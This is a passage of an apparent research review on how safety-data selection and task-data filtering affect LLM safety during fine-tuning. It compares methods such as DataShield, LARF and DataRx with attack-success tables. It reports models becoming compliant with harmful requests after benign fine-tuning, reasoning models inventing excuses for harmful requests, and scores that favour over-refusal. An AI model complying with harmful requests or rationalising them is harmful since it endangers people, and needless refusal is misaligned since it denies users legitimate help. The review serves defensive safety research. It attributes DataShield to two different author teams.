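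For a question about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the example's score was the difference, 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, both responses were refusals. The dataset's scored 0.148 and the model's 0.172, giving the example a score of −0.02. The lowest score Zhang and colleagues print, −0.27, is for a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, where the model refused and the dataset's response went along with the idea.

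The score measures refusal rather than safety. In one of the highest-scoring examples, the model's answer about Mount Rushmore begins by warning that defacing the monument is illegal and a bad idea. In another, the model advises against insulting people's appearance. Training on such examples may replace safe advice with a flat refusal, at some risk of over-refusal.

To test whether the model's own response matters, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 examples in two ways. One method used only the refusal score of the dataset's response, so it selected the clearest refusals regardless of what the model already does. The other used the full safety adaptation score. The table shows the attack success rate after training, averaged over three benchmarks. Models are ordered by their starting rate on one of those benchmarks, DirectHarm4.

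| Model | Starting rate | Aegis: dataset's response only | Aegis: full score | BeaverTails: dataset's response only | BeaverTails: full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 9.50% | 2.26% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 1.63% |
| Llama 3 | 12.75% | 3.36% | 0.67% | 6.74% | 3.22% |
| Mistral | 65.50% | 4.67% | 1.76% | 45.36% | 40.22% |

Taking the model's own response into account lowered the average in all six comparisons, but not the rate on every benchmark. With Aegis data, Llama 3's rate fell from 6.50% to zero on HarmBench but rose from 1.50% to 2.00% on DirectHarm4.

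The benefit in percentage points was larger for models that started out less safe. With both datasets, it was smallest for Qwen2.5 and largest for Mistral. In relative terms, Llama 3 benefited most in both cases, with reductions of 80% and 52%, while Mistral's rate fell by only 11% with BeaverTails. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Zhang and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The ablation is better evidence about which examples help a given model than about which models need the most help.

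The method also differs from GR-SAP in taking its requests from a public dataset. The model did not write these requests, so a developer can search them for failures that the model's own data would miss. A safe model will still have fewer such failures, and the search requires running the model on every candidate request.

### How quickly safety data stops helping

If a model learns less from examples of refusals it would already give, further safety data should help less as the model becomes safer. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They trained separate copies on different numbers of examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a public safety dataset, and tested each copy on 2,000 other prompts from the same dataset. The last column converts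 their percentages into counts.

| Safety examples | Unsafe rate | Unsafe answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 55 |
| 800 | 1.85% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 20 |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 17 |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 16 |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 14 |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 14 |

Going from 600 to 1,000 examples removed 35 unsafe answers, and another 800 examples removed only 6 more. All the runs began from the same model, so differences between developers can't explain the pattern, as they might in the comparison of OLMo 2 and Llama 3. But the test prompts closely resembled the training data, and a model may stop improving on familiar requests while still failing on others. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, which used different data and a different test, about 22% of answers were still harmful after training with 1,000 safety examples.

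Li and colleagues also compared 2,400 randomly chosen examples with complete datasets, using six sets of harmful prompts from other sources. They trained the same version of Llama 3.1 8B and a second model, Qwen3.5 9B Base. The table shows the average unsafe rate.

| Model and dataset | 2,400 examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000 examples) | 2.26% | 1.97% |
| Qwen3.5, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000 examples) | 5.06% | 2.75% |
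| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) | 17.74% | 10.75% |
| Qwen3.5, WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) | 10.22% | 10.12% |

In the first three rows, the model with more harm left to remove gained more from the additional data. The fourth row is an exception. Qwen3.5 still gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time, but a hundred times as much data made almost no difference. More examples of the same kind will not necessarily make a model safer, even if its unsafe rate is high.

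Too much safety data can make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the mixing ratio from 0.1 to 0.3, Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% after training on MATH. They suggest the additional data introduces noise. A shortage of hard examples may also contribute, since a ratio of 0.3 calls for about 1,075 of them in a run of this size. But a shortage can't easily explain the increase in harm, because it would dilute the hard examples without reducing their number.

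A very small amount of safety data can be enough to keep an initially safe model safe during fine-tuning. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They found that training on mathematics or code led these models to produce excuses for harmful requests, such as that a user asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional. The original chat models had attack success rates below 5% on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts. After training on 1,000 science and mathematics examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a rate of 80.2%.

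When Yong and Bach repeated the training with 50 safety-reasoning examples added, the rate was 4.9%. Each of these examples includes a chain of thought that works through a safety policy before responding. The original model would have refused many of the same requests, but it did not write chains of thought in this form, so it could still learn a lot from these examples. Whether an example is easy for a model therefore depends partly on the format the new task requires.

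A Llama version trained with the same 50 examples had a rate of 8.1% on StrongReject and 24.6% on WildJailbreak. A comparable model trained on the full set of 1,000 did only slightly better, at 7.8% and 21.4%, although its developers added the safety data after the reasoning training instead of mixing the two. Both sets contained only plain harmful requests, and Yong and Bach conclude that safety-reasoning data also needs adversarial ones. Another team's training method, RECAP, lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 11.3%, so safety training could still improve the model even though 1,000 examples did little better than 50.

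## Filtering task data: the gain follows fragility more than the starting refusal rate

Filtering task data is meant to stop fine-tuning from weakening the refusals a model already has, whereas revising safety data gives a model refusals it lacks. A filter can usually do little more than prevent the damage the removed examples would have caused, so its value should depend on the model's fragility. A model that gives very few harmful answers at the start may still gain a great deal.

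### Why content classifiers miss damaging examples

A content classifier looks for harmful material, but the examples that weaken refusal often contain none. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a filter called LARF and examined the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked as most damaging to Llama 3. Of the responses in those examples, 516 went through their subject point by point, compared with about 276 in an average 1,000. The responses were also longer, averaging 354 tokens compared with 138. The team suggests that because models usually refuse briefly, training on long, structured answers makes them less likely to refuse.

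In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to rank the examples in Dolly by how likely they were to be unsafe, then separately fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 examples from each end of the ranking. Their main test was DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation that fine-tuned models are especially prone to answer. Llama 3's attack success rate was 12.75% before fine-tuning. It rose to 82.50% after training on the examples Llama Guard rated least safe, and to 66.75% even after training on those it rated safest. With the team's own ranking, the rate was 91.00% after training on the least safe examples and 2.00% after training on the safest.

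### How DataShield ranks examples

DataShield rests on the idea that harmless data makes a model more compliant in general, including with harmful requests. The first step is to find out what compliance looks like inside the model. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the model's hidden states averaged over the tokens of each response. At every layer l, they subtracted the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers:

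v_l = mean of h_l(x, harmful answer) − mean of h_l(x, refusal)

The result is the compliance direction. The further a response's hidden state lies along it, the more the response resembles compliance.

The second step is to choose the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of response best. Each layer gets a compliance-aware score:

CAS(l) = (v_lᵀ B_l v_l) / (v_lᵀ (B_l + W_l) v_l)

Here B_l measures how far apart the averages of the two groups are, and W_l measures how much responses vary within each group. The score approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. The best layer was the 14th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 19th in Qwen2.5.

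The third step scores the task data. For a prompt x, let y′ be the dataset's response and y the response that the model would have written. At the chosen layer, with v scaled to length 1, the compliance shift score is

CSS(x) = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

A high score means the dataset's response is much more compliant than the model's own. DataRx, which selects safety data, uses a similar comparison to find refusals that a model would not have given.

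Generating a response to every prompt would take too long, so the team replaced h(y) with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. To check this shortcut, they compared average scores for several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were, and found correlations above 0.9. But these datasets included outright refusals and enthusiastic acceptances, which are easy to tell apart, so the check is weaker evidence that the shortcut can rank thousands of ordinary Alpaca answers.

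Finally, the developer removes the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples took half an hour on one GPU.

The filter also changes the mix of data. In Dolly, brainstorming and open questions are much more common among the high-scoring examples, while classification and questions about a supplied passage dominate the low-scoring ones. One high-scoring example is a long reflection on parenthood, and one low-scoring example asks whether cats have wings. A developer who wants a model to give open-ended advice could lose some of the most relevant data. Zhang and colleagues tested the filtered models for safety but not for usefulness.

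### Similar starting rates, different gains

The team fine-tuned three models on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and again on the 8,000 left after filtering. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4. Damage is how much fine-tuning without filtering raised the rate from its starting value, and gain is how much lower the rate was with filtering.

| Model | Start | Unfiltered | Filtered | Damage (points) | Gain (points) |
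|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 11.00 | 9.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 50.75 | 29.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 52.25 | 35.00 |

The three models' starting rates were within 3.25 points of each other, but Qwen2.5 gained almost four times as much as Llama 3. The models that started safer gained more.

The other two tests were HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests, and HEx-PHI, the set that Qi and colleagues compiled. On these too, the models that lost more safety without filtering gained more from it.

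| Test | Llama 3: damage, gain | Llama 3.1: damage, gain | Qwen2.5: damage, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.00, 16.00 | 38.00, 33.00 | 45.00, 39.00 |
| HEx-PHI | 8.97, 8.62 | 26.55, 24.14 | 40.69, 40.35 |

Starting refusal rates had no consistent relationship with the gains from filtering. The model that gained most had the lowest starting rate on DirectHarm4, the middle one on HarmBench and the highest on HEx-PHI.

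Damage and gain match partly because both are differences from the unfiltered rate, so if chance made that rate unusually high, both would rise. The team reports one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

The amount of damage limits how much filtering can help, but the gain also depends on the quality of the filter. Unfiltered Dolly did nearly the same damage to both models, raising the harmful response rate on DirectHarm4 to 79.00% for Llama 3 and 80.50% for Llama 3.1. Filtering lowered Llama 3's rate by 19.00 points and Llama 3.1's by 33.50. Llama 3 still answered 60.00% of the requests harmfully, so the 80% of Dolly left after filtering must have contained plenty of damaging examples.

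The Dolly results for Qwen2.5 are unusable. Its unfiltered rates on all three tests match, to two decimal places, those of Llama 3 with a rival filter, and another Qwen2.5 row repeats a Llama 3 row. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves no baseline for calculating Qwen2.5's gain.

Fragility depends on the data as well as the model. Llama 3's damage on DirectHarm4 was 11.00 points after training on Alpaca and 66.25 points after training on Dolly. The amount of data matters too. After training on only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3 was the most damaged of the three models, at 36.75%, while the other two were at 26.25%. A developer therefore can't measure a model's fragility on one dataset and assume it will be the same on every other.

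### Checking the pattern with other filters

LARF ranks examples by a related method. Li and colleagues first scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% and 20%, and chose the layer where this most changed how many of 110 dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts the model refused. They then scored each task example by how much closer its hidden state at that layer was to those of harmful answers than to those of refusals. Unlike DataShield's score, LARF's doesn't depend on what the model itself would have written.

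In the Alpaca experiment above, LARF lowered the DirectHarm4 rate by 8.75 points in Llama 3, 22.25 in Llama 3.1 and 27.00 in Qwen2.5, the same order as with DataShield. Both filters were compared against the same unfiltered runs, so the LARF results are not independent evidence about fragility, but they show that the pattern isn't specific to DataShield. Two older filters, Bi-Anchoring and GradSafe, lowered the rate by at most 9.75 points in any model and did not follow the pattern, so a fragile model benefits only if the filter finds the right examples.

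Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on code, medical questions and mathematics, after removing either 2,000 random examples or the 2,000 that LARF ranked highest. The last three columns are averages calculated from their DirectHarm4 results on the three tasks.

| Model | Starting rate | Random removal | LARF | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.25% | 13.33% | 11.67% | 1.67 |
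| Llama 3 | 11.25% | 25.33% | 22.92% | 2.42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.25% | 29.83% | 25.83% | 4.00 |

Again, the model with the lowest starting rate ended up most harmful without the filter and gained most from it. But five of the nine individual gains were 0.75 points or less, which is at most three prompts out of 400. The damage can't be calculated by subtraction because Llama Guard judged the starting rates and GPT-4o judged the rest.

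On HarmBench and HEx-PHI, Li and colleagues give exactly the same starting rates for Llama 3.1 as Zhang and colleagues give for Llama 3, so one of the papers may have the two models swapped. On DirectHarm4, the two models' rates are close enough that a swap would not change the conclusion.

Results from larger models don't fit the pattern. After training on medical questions, Llama 3 70B had a rate of 56.50% with random removal and 55.75% with LARF. Qwen2.5 72B was much less harmful, but LARF lowered its rate more, from 26.25% with random removal to 20.25%.

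A second, unrelated method, *DataShield*, gives clearer support. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) scored examples using three models and then trained four others on the filtered data, which tests whether one filtered dataset can serve many models. The table shows HEx-PHI results after removing 20% of Alpaca.

| Model | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
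| Phi-3 Medium | 62.0% | 17.2% | 44.8 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 16.1% | 28.0 | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 11.4% | 20.7 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 8.8% | 15.4 | 64% |

Filtering cut each model's rate of harmful answers by roughly the same proportion, so the most harmful model improved by the most points. These averages over several runs are steadier than single results. But the rate without filtering includes both harm present before fine-tuning and harm that fine-tuning added, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

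*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes learning a weight for every task example by training two copies of a model, one on the task data alone and one on the task data together with a trusted safe dataset. If the second copy fits an example worse than the first, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and its weight falls. The experiments mostly used a version that takes less compute because it needs only the second copy.

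SEAL's main experiment mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, which made the data much easier to filter than Alpaca. The team measured win rates, or how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to that of a model trained on all the data. On HEx-PHI prompts, SEAL's win rate was 69.3% with Llama 3 and 61.5% with Merlinite 7B, compared with 56.3% and 50.0% for random removal. When all the data was harmless, SEAL's win rate with Llama 2 was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random removal. Win rates don't measure how many answers were harmful, so we can't use them to tell whether more damaged models gain more. In the Alpaca experiment by Zhang and colleagues, SEAL cut the DirectHarm4 rate by 7.50 points in Llama 3, 19.25 in Llama 3.1 and 18.00 in Qwen2.5. Llama 3, the least damaged model, again gained least.

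### Filtering a large dataset by gradient

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) ranked examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model's weights. If an innocent-looking example and a harmful answer have similar gradients, training on either changes the weights in a similar way.

The team applied this to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, using 43,469 harmful answers from SafeRLHF for comparison. To reduce computation, they calculated gradients in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the gradient at each layer to 64 numbers. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the harmful answers and named the rest SafeTulu.

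They then trained four models three times each and tested their robustness with GCG, an automated attack. For comparison, they removed either a random 20% of Tulu 3 or the 20% that a language model, prompted to judge content, rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Content judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
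| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

In the three small models, the content judge made almost no difference, while SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 11 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, random removal alone accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.7-point drop. Over-refusal fell slightly in three models and rose by 1.6 points in OLMo 2, so the models did not become more robust by refusing everything.

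Removing too much data can cancel the benefit of filtering. In Llama 3.2 1B, the content judge worked best at 10% removal, where the success rate was 35.0%. At 40% removal the rate was 43.0%, worse than with no filtering. The gradient filter worked best at 20% removal, and at 40% it had no benefit. This may be because both filters discard much of the safety data in Tulu 3. At 20% removal, the gradient filter dropped 39.4% of the WildJailbreak examples, including a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Filtering the task data before mixing in safety data would avoid this loss.

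Reddy and colleagues compare models trained on different versions of Tulu 3 but don't include safety scores from before training. Their results are good evidence that gradients find damaging examples that a content judge misses, but they can't show whether more fragile models gain more.

### How far starting safety predicts damage

If safer models were also less fragile, a developer could still use the starting refusal rate to estimate the damage from fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this most broadly in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds for each. All the runs in the table used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The rates are the share of harmful requests the model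 complied with.

| Model | Before | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 59.0% | 58.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 21.9% | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 47.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 35.8% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 21.9% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 33.7% | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 23.6% | 16.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 91.7% | 67.4 |

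The first two models began at the same rate, but one model's rate rose almost three times as much as the other's. Gemma 3 began at ten times Llama 3.1's rate and ended well below it. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the starting rate and the largest rise is about −0.1, or practically none. Ministral began as the least safe model and also deteriorated most, so a poor starting rate doesn't protect a model from getting worse.

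OLMo 2 is clearly not robust to fine-tuning in general, even though it changed little in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. There, fine-tuning without safety data raised its average harmful score over five tasks, including GSM8K, by only a fraction of a point. But when Cao and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, its compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different training settings and test prompts.

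Results also vary by chance. Runs that differed only in random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. Differences of a few points between single runs, like many in the LARF experiments, are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares two aligned versions of Llama 3, which avoids differences between model families. The versions are labelled Align-256 and Align-10k, presumably after the number of alignment examples. Both started with an attack success rate of 0%. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% for Align-256 and 59.6% for Align-10k. Align-256 was considerably more fragile, although the starting test could not distinguish between the two.

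### What might make a model fragile

Fine-tuning could weaken refusal in two ways. The model might stop recognising harmful requests, or it might still recognise them and comply anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

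d′ = (difference between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests) / (pooled standard deviation)

Every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, kept at least 97% of the original separation at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer begins, models whose compliance rose by at least 10 points kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. The more a model's compliance rose, the less separation remained at that token, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

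One request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. The team scored it just before the model answered, on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. The score was 1.02 for the original Llama 3.1. It was still 1.01 after training on GSM8K, and the model refused, but after training on Alpaca it fell to 0.52 and the model began planning the robbery.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuned models still detect harm but act on it less. It does not prove that the change just before the answer causes the compliance, since a probe shows what information is present, not what the model uses. Zhang and colleagues add some causal evidence by choosing training data according to its effect on compliance. Llama 3's DirectHarm4 rate rose to 63.75% after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest compliance shift scores and fell to 1.50% after training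 on those with the lowest. High-scoring examples also tend to be longer and more open-ended, so properties other than compliance may have contributed.

One proposed explanation for why some models shift further towards compliance than others is that safety training affects mainly the first few tokens of a response, so a small change there can undo it. The change that Cao and colleagues found does occur where the model computes the first token of its answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that damaged models differ from the originals most in the opening tokens of their responses. But neither team measured whether refusal is more concentrated in the opening tokens in more fragile models. If it is equally concentrated there in all models, it can't explain why some shift further than others.

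Another possibility is that fragile models are more likely to refuse the prompts in the task data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote the prompts of 100 harmless Alpaca examples at four levels, each more likely than the last to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse, and kept the answers the same. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts. After training on each set, its harm score was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.01 before training. This fits the gradient rule, since a helpful answer is an unlikely response to a prompt that the model would refuse. The same dataset could then reduce a cautious model's safety more than a permissive one's, which would help explain how a model can have both a low starting rate and high fragility. However, the experiment used one model and one random seed, and the comparison between models has not yet been made.

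## Safety data from outside sources: when safer models need curation most

When a model generates its own safety data, the answers are about as safe as the model, but the safety of a public dataset depends on who wrote and labelled its answers. If those answers are less safe than the model's own, training on them can make the model more harmful, so a low starting harmful score is a reason to check the data more carefully.

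### How unsafe answers get into safety datasets

Fang and colleagues compared GR-SAP with two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. Both deliberately include many unsafe answers because researchers use them to train guard models, which need safe and unsafe examples. A developer who wants a model to imitate only the safe answers has to filter out the unsafe ones first.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the *BeaverTails* dataset by giving Alpaca-7B, an early model with weak safety training, provocative questions that people had written to test chatbots. They sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes output unusually random. In the larger of the dataset's two releases, 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe".

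Ji and colleagues label a question and answer as safe if together they pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A "safe" answer from Alpaca may therefore be a refusal, or it may engage with a harmful question but turn out to be harmless, perhaps because it is too vague to be useful. A more capable model that learns to engage with such questions may go on to answer them in useful detail.

Annotators also disagree, with an agreement rate of 81.68% in the larger release. If that is the chance that two labels for the same answer match, a second annotator would contradict about one in five of the "safe" labels. Each answer has 3.34 labels on average, listed as separate entries, so deleting only the entries labelled unsafe would keep an answer that two people called unsafe and one called safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites the same agreement rate as a reason BeaverTails labels often change when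 another judge re-checks them.

Aegis has a similar origin but contains many more deliberate refusals. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) generated answers for *Aegis2.0* with Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests. To balance the data, they told a second model, Gemma 2 27B, to turn down harmful requests in various ways, such as refusing directly, explaining the consequences or offering other help. These 5,200 responses make up 30% of the 17,368 request–response pairs.

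At least three annotators from a team of twelve labelled each Aegis conversation as a whole. If most of its annotators called a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on the response alone, since a refusal is safe even when the request is not. Annotators could also choose "needs caution" for unclear cases. Ghosh and colleagues treated that label as safe when they trained their guard models, and a developer who does the same will keep some borderline answers.

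Another weakness of preference datasets is that their labels are relative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails. Annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and often both were unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to conceal a licence plate to steal petrol, and the preferred response suggests hiding the plate in the boot of the car.

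### Four models, two datasets

Before training, Fang and colleagues removed every BeaverTails and Aegis example that lacked a response or was labeled "unsafe". They then mixed each dataset into the task data at a ratio of 0.1, as they did with GR-SAP. The table gives average harmful scores over the five tasks, with standard deviations.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
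| OLMo 2 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 14.01 ± 0.58 | 2.53 ± 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 ± 0.25 | 31.60 ± 2.14 | 3.62 ± 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 ± 0.21 | 42.21 ± 2.19 | 11.78 ± 2.98 |
| Mistral | 45.54 ± 0.85 | 43.42 ± 1.90 | 12.81 ± 2.99 |

BeaverTails multiplied OLMo 2's harmful score by about 15, Llama 3's by 5 and Qwen2.5's by 2.6. Mistral's average barely changed, falling on three tasks and rising on two. The safer the model was at the start, the larger the relative increase. In absolute terms, however, the score rose by about 25 percentage points for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and by 13 for OLMo 2.

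With the same unsafe examples removed each time, the Aegis dataset made three of the models safer but made the safest one, OLMo 2, less safe. OLMo 2's score (higher is less safe) rose on all five tasks, by an average of 1.58 points, or about four times the standard deviation. The other models' scores fell on all five. The improvement is clear for Mistral, whose score fell by almost 33 points, but less certain for Llama 3, whose results varied widely between runs.

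Fang and colleagues attribute the harm to low-quality or noisy examples that nobody had rigorously verified. Outside data may also do harm because it differs from the data that first made the model safe, but that can't explain why BeaverTails did far more damage than Aegis. In their MAUVE comparison with OLMo 2's original safety data, BeaverTails responses were slightly more similar, scoring 0.265 to Aegis's 0.219.

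### A pull towards the data

The simplified case used earlier to compare exclusion with revision suggests why one dataset can have opposite effects. If a model complies with a harmful request with probability u, a refusal in the training data pushes it towards refusing by u, and a compliant answer pushes it away by 1 − u. Suppose that a share q of the dataset's answers comply. The average push towards refusing is

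(1 − q) × u − q × (1 − u) = u − q

Each model moves towards the data's rate of compliance. If 5% of the answers in the data comply, a model that complies 40% of the time gets a push of 0.35 towards refusing, while a model that complies 1% of the time gets a push of 0.04 towards complying.

A rough version of this idea for harmful scores is

change in harmful score = k(d − h)

where h is the model's score after fine-tuning without safety data, d is the level that the data pulls towards, and k is the share of the gap that training closes. The formula and the fits below are a new calculation from the averages in the table, and Fang and colleagues don't propose them.

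With Aegis, OLMo 2's score rose by 1.58 points from 0.95%, and Mistral's fell by 32.73 points from 45.54%. These two changes give k ≈ 0.77 and d ≈ 3.0%, so Aegis should harm any model that starts below 3.0% and help any model that starts above it. A formula with two unknowns can always fit two results exactly, so only the other two models can test it. The table includes the same calculation for BeaverTails, which gives k ≈ 0.34 and d ≈ 39%.

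| Model | Aegis: predicted | Aegis: actual | BeaverTails: predicted | BeaverTails: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.76% | 3.62% | 17.5% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.09% | 11.78% | 24.2% | 42.21% |

The prediction for Llama 3 on Aegis is very close, but the standard deviation is 2.05, so a much worse prediction would also have looked acceptable. For Qwen2.5, the formula predicts a gain of 10.3 points, more than twice the actual 4.6. The data may not cover the kinds of failure that remain in this model. Most of Qwen2.5's starting harm came from disguised requests, and GR-SAP, which used entirely different data, left the model at a similar 10.70%. The formula uses a single number for each model, so it can't account for differences in the kinds of failure.

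The formula fails on BeaverTails. It predicts that the safest model, OLMo 2, will rise by the most points because it is furthest from the data, but OLMo 2 rose only about half as much as Llama 3. OLMo 2 may move less than the other models when trained on unsafe answers. If so, the Aegis fit is also doubtful, because it assumes that all the models close the same share of the gap.

The share of unsafe answers in a dataset also differs from d, because a model can learn a general habit of engaging with harmful requests from harmless answers, and BeaverTails contains many such answers. The formula is best treated as a reason to expect a crossover point, below which a dataset does harm, rather than as a way to calculate that point.

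### What selection gains

In the DataRx work, Zhang and colleagues used the same two datasets but chose examples either at random or by safety adaptation score, which favours refusals that the model would not have given itself. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per run. The table shows the average attack success rate.

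| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails: random | BeaverTails: selected | Aegis: random | Aegis: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 20.24% | 59.23% | 13.70% | 7.50% | 4.31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 50.08% | 12.29% | 13.77% | 4.64% |
| Mistral | 78.75% | 88.31% | 62.43% | 37.77% | 29.96% |

With BeaverTails, selection lowered the rate by 45.53 points in Llama 3, 37.79 in Qwen2.5 and 25.88 in Mistral. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 started out much safer than Mistral and gained more, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found for revision. With Aegis, the reductions were 3.19, 9.13 and 7.81 points respectively, with no clear relation to starting safety. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. Another table in their paper gives different figures for Llama 3, but the differences are too small to change the BeaverTails ordering.

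The reversal depends on whether selection is compared with random examples or with no safety data. Part of each gain over random examples comes from avoiding the harm they do, and the rest is an improvement over using no safety data.

| Model | Harm avoided (points) | Improvement on no safety data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38.99 | 6.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.02 | 6.77 |
| Mistral | 9.56 | 16.32 |

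Mistral, the least safe model, improved most compared with its result without safety data. The safer models gained more from curation only because random BeaverTails examples had made them so much less safe. Random examples could worsen Mistral less because its rate was already 78.75% and could rise by at most 21.25 points. A developer could avoid this damage without any scoring method by leaving BeaverTails out.

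Most of the benefit also seems to come from DataRx's simple rule of considering only examples in which a harmful request is refused, whereas random sampling takes any example. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) had already proposed choosing safety examples by whether they refuse or explain, and by how widely they cover the categories of harm. When Zhang and colleagues used one of those methods, keeping the refusals that WildGuard identified and sampling evenly across categories, the BeaverTails rate was 27.89% for Llama 3, 22.65% for Qwen2.5 and 71.72% for Mistral. This method achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from DataRx, but it still left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than they were with no safety data.

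Even Aegis contains examples that can severely weaken a model's refusals. When Zhang and colleagues picked the examples with the longest responses, Llama 3's rate rose to 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for random Aegis examples. The level a dataset moves a model towards therefore depends on which examples the developer takes from it.

### Whose answers are safer

Rewriting the dataset's answers is a more direct way to test whether it matters how they compare with the model's own. Zhang and colleagues tried self-distillation, in which the model rewrites the answers in its own way before it is fine-tuned on them. This should bring the answers closer to the model's own level of safety.

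| Model | BeaverTails: original answers | BeaverTails: rewritten | Aegis: original answers | Aegis: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 59.23% | 21.50% | 7.50% | 12.22% |
| Qwen2.5 | 50.08% | 35.38% | 13.77% | 20.72% |
| Mistral | 88.31% | 82.21% | 37.77% | 39.90% |

Rewriting BeaverTails lowered the rate in every model, greatly in Llama 3 but very little in Mistral, whose own answers are often unsafe. Rewriting Aegis raised the rate in every model, as one would expect if the Aegis answers were safer than the models' own. The pull account predicts both results. However, rewriting also changes the style and length of the answers, and the small increase for Mistral may be due to chance.

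The safety examples that made Llama 2 so much safer in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment were BeaverTails questions with new answers, so the problem with BeaverTails seems to be mainly its answers rather than its questions.

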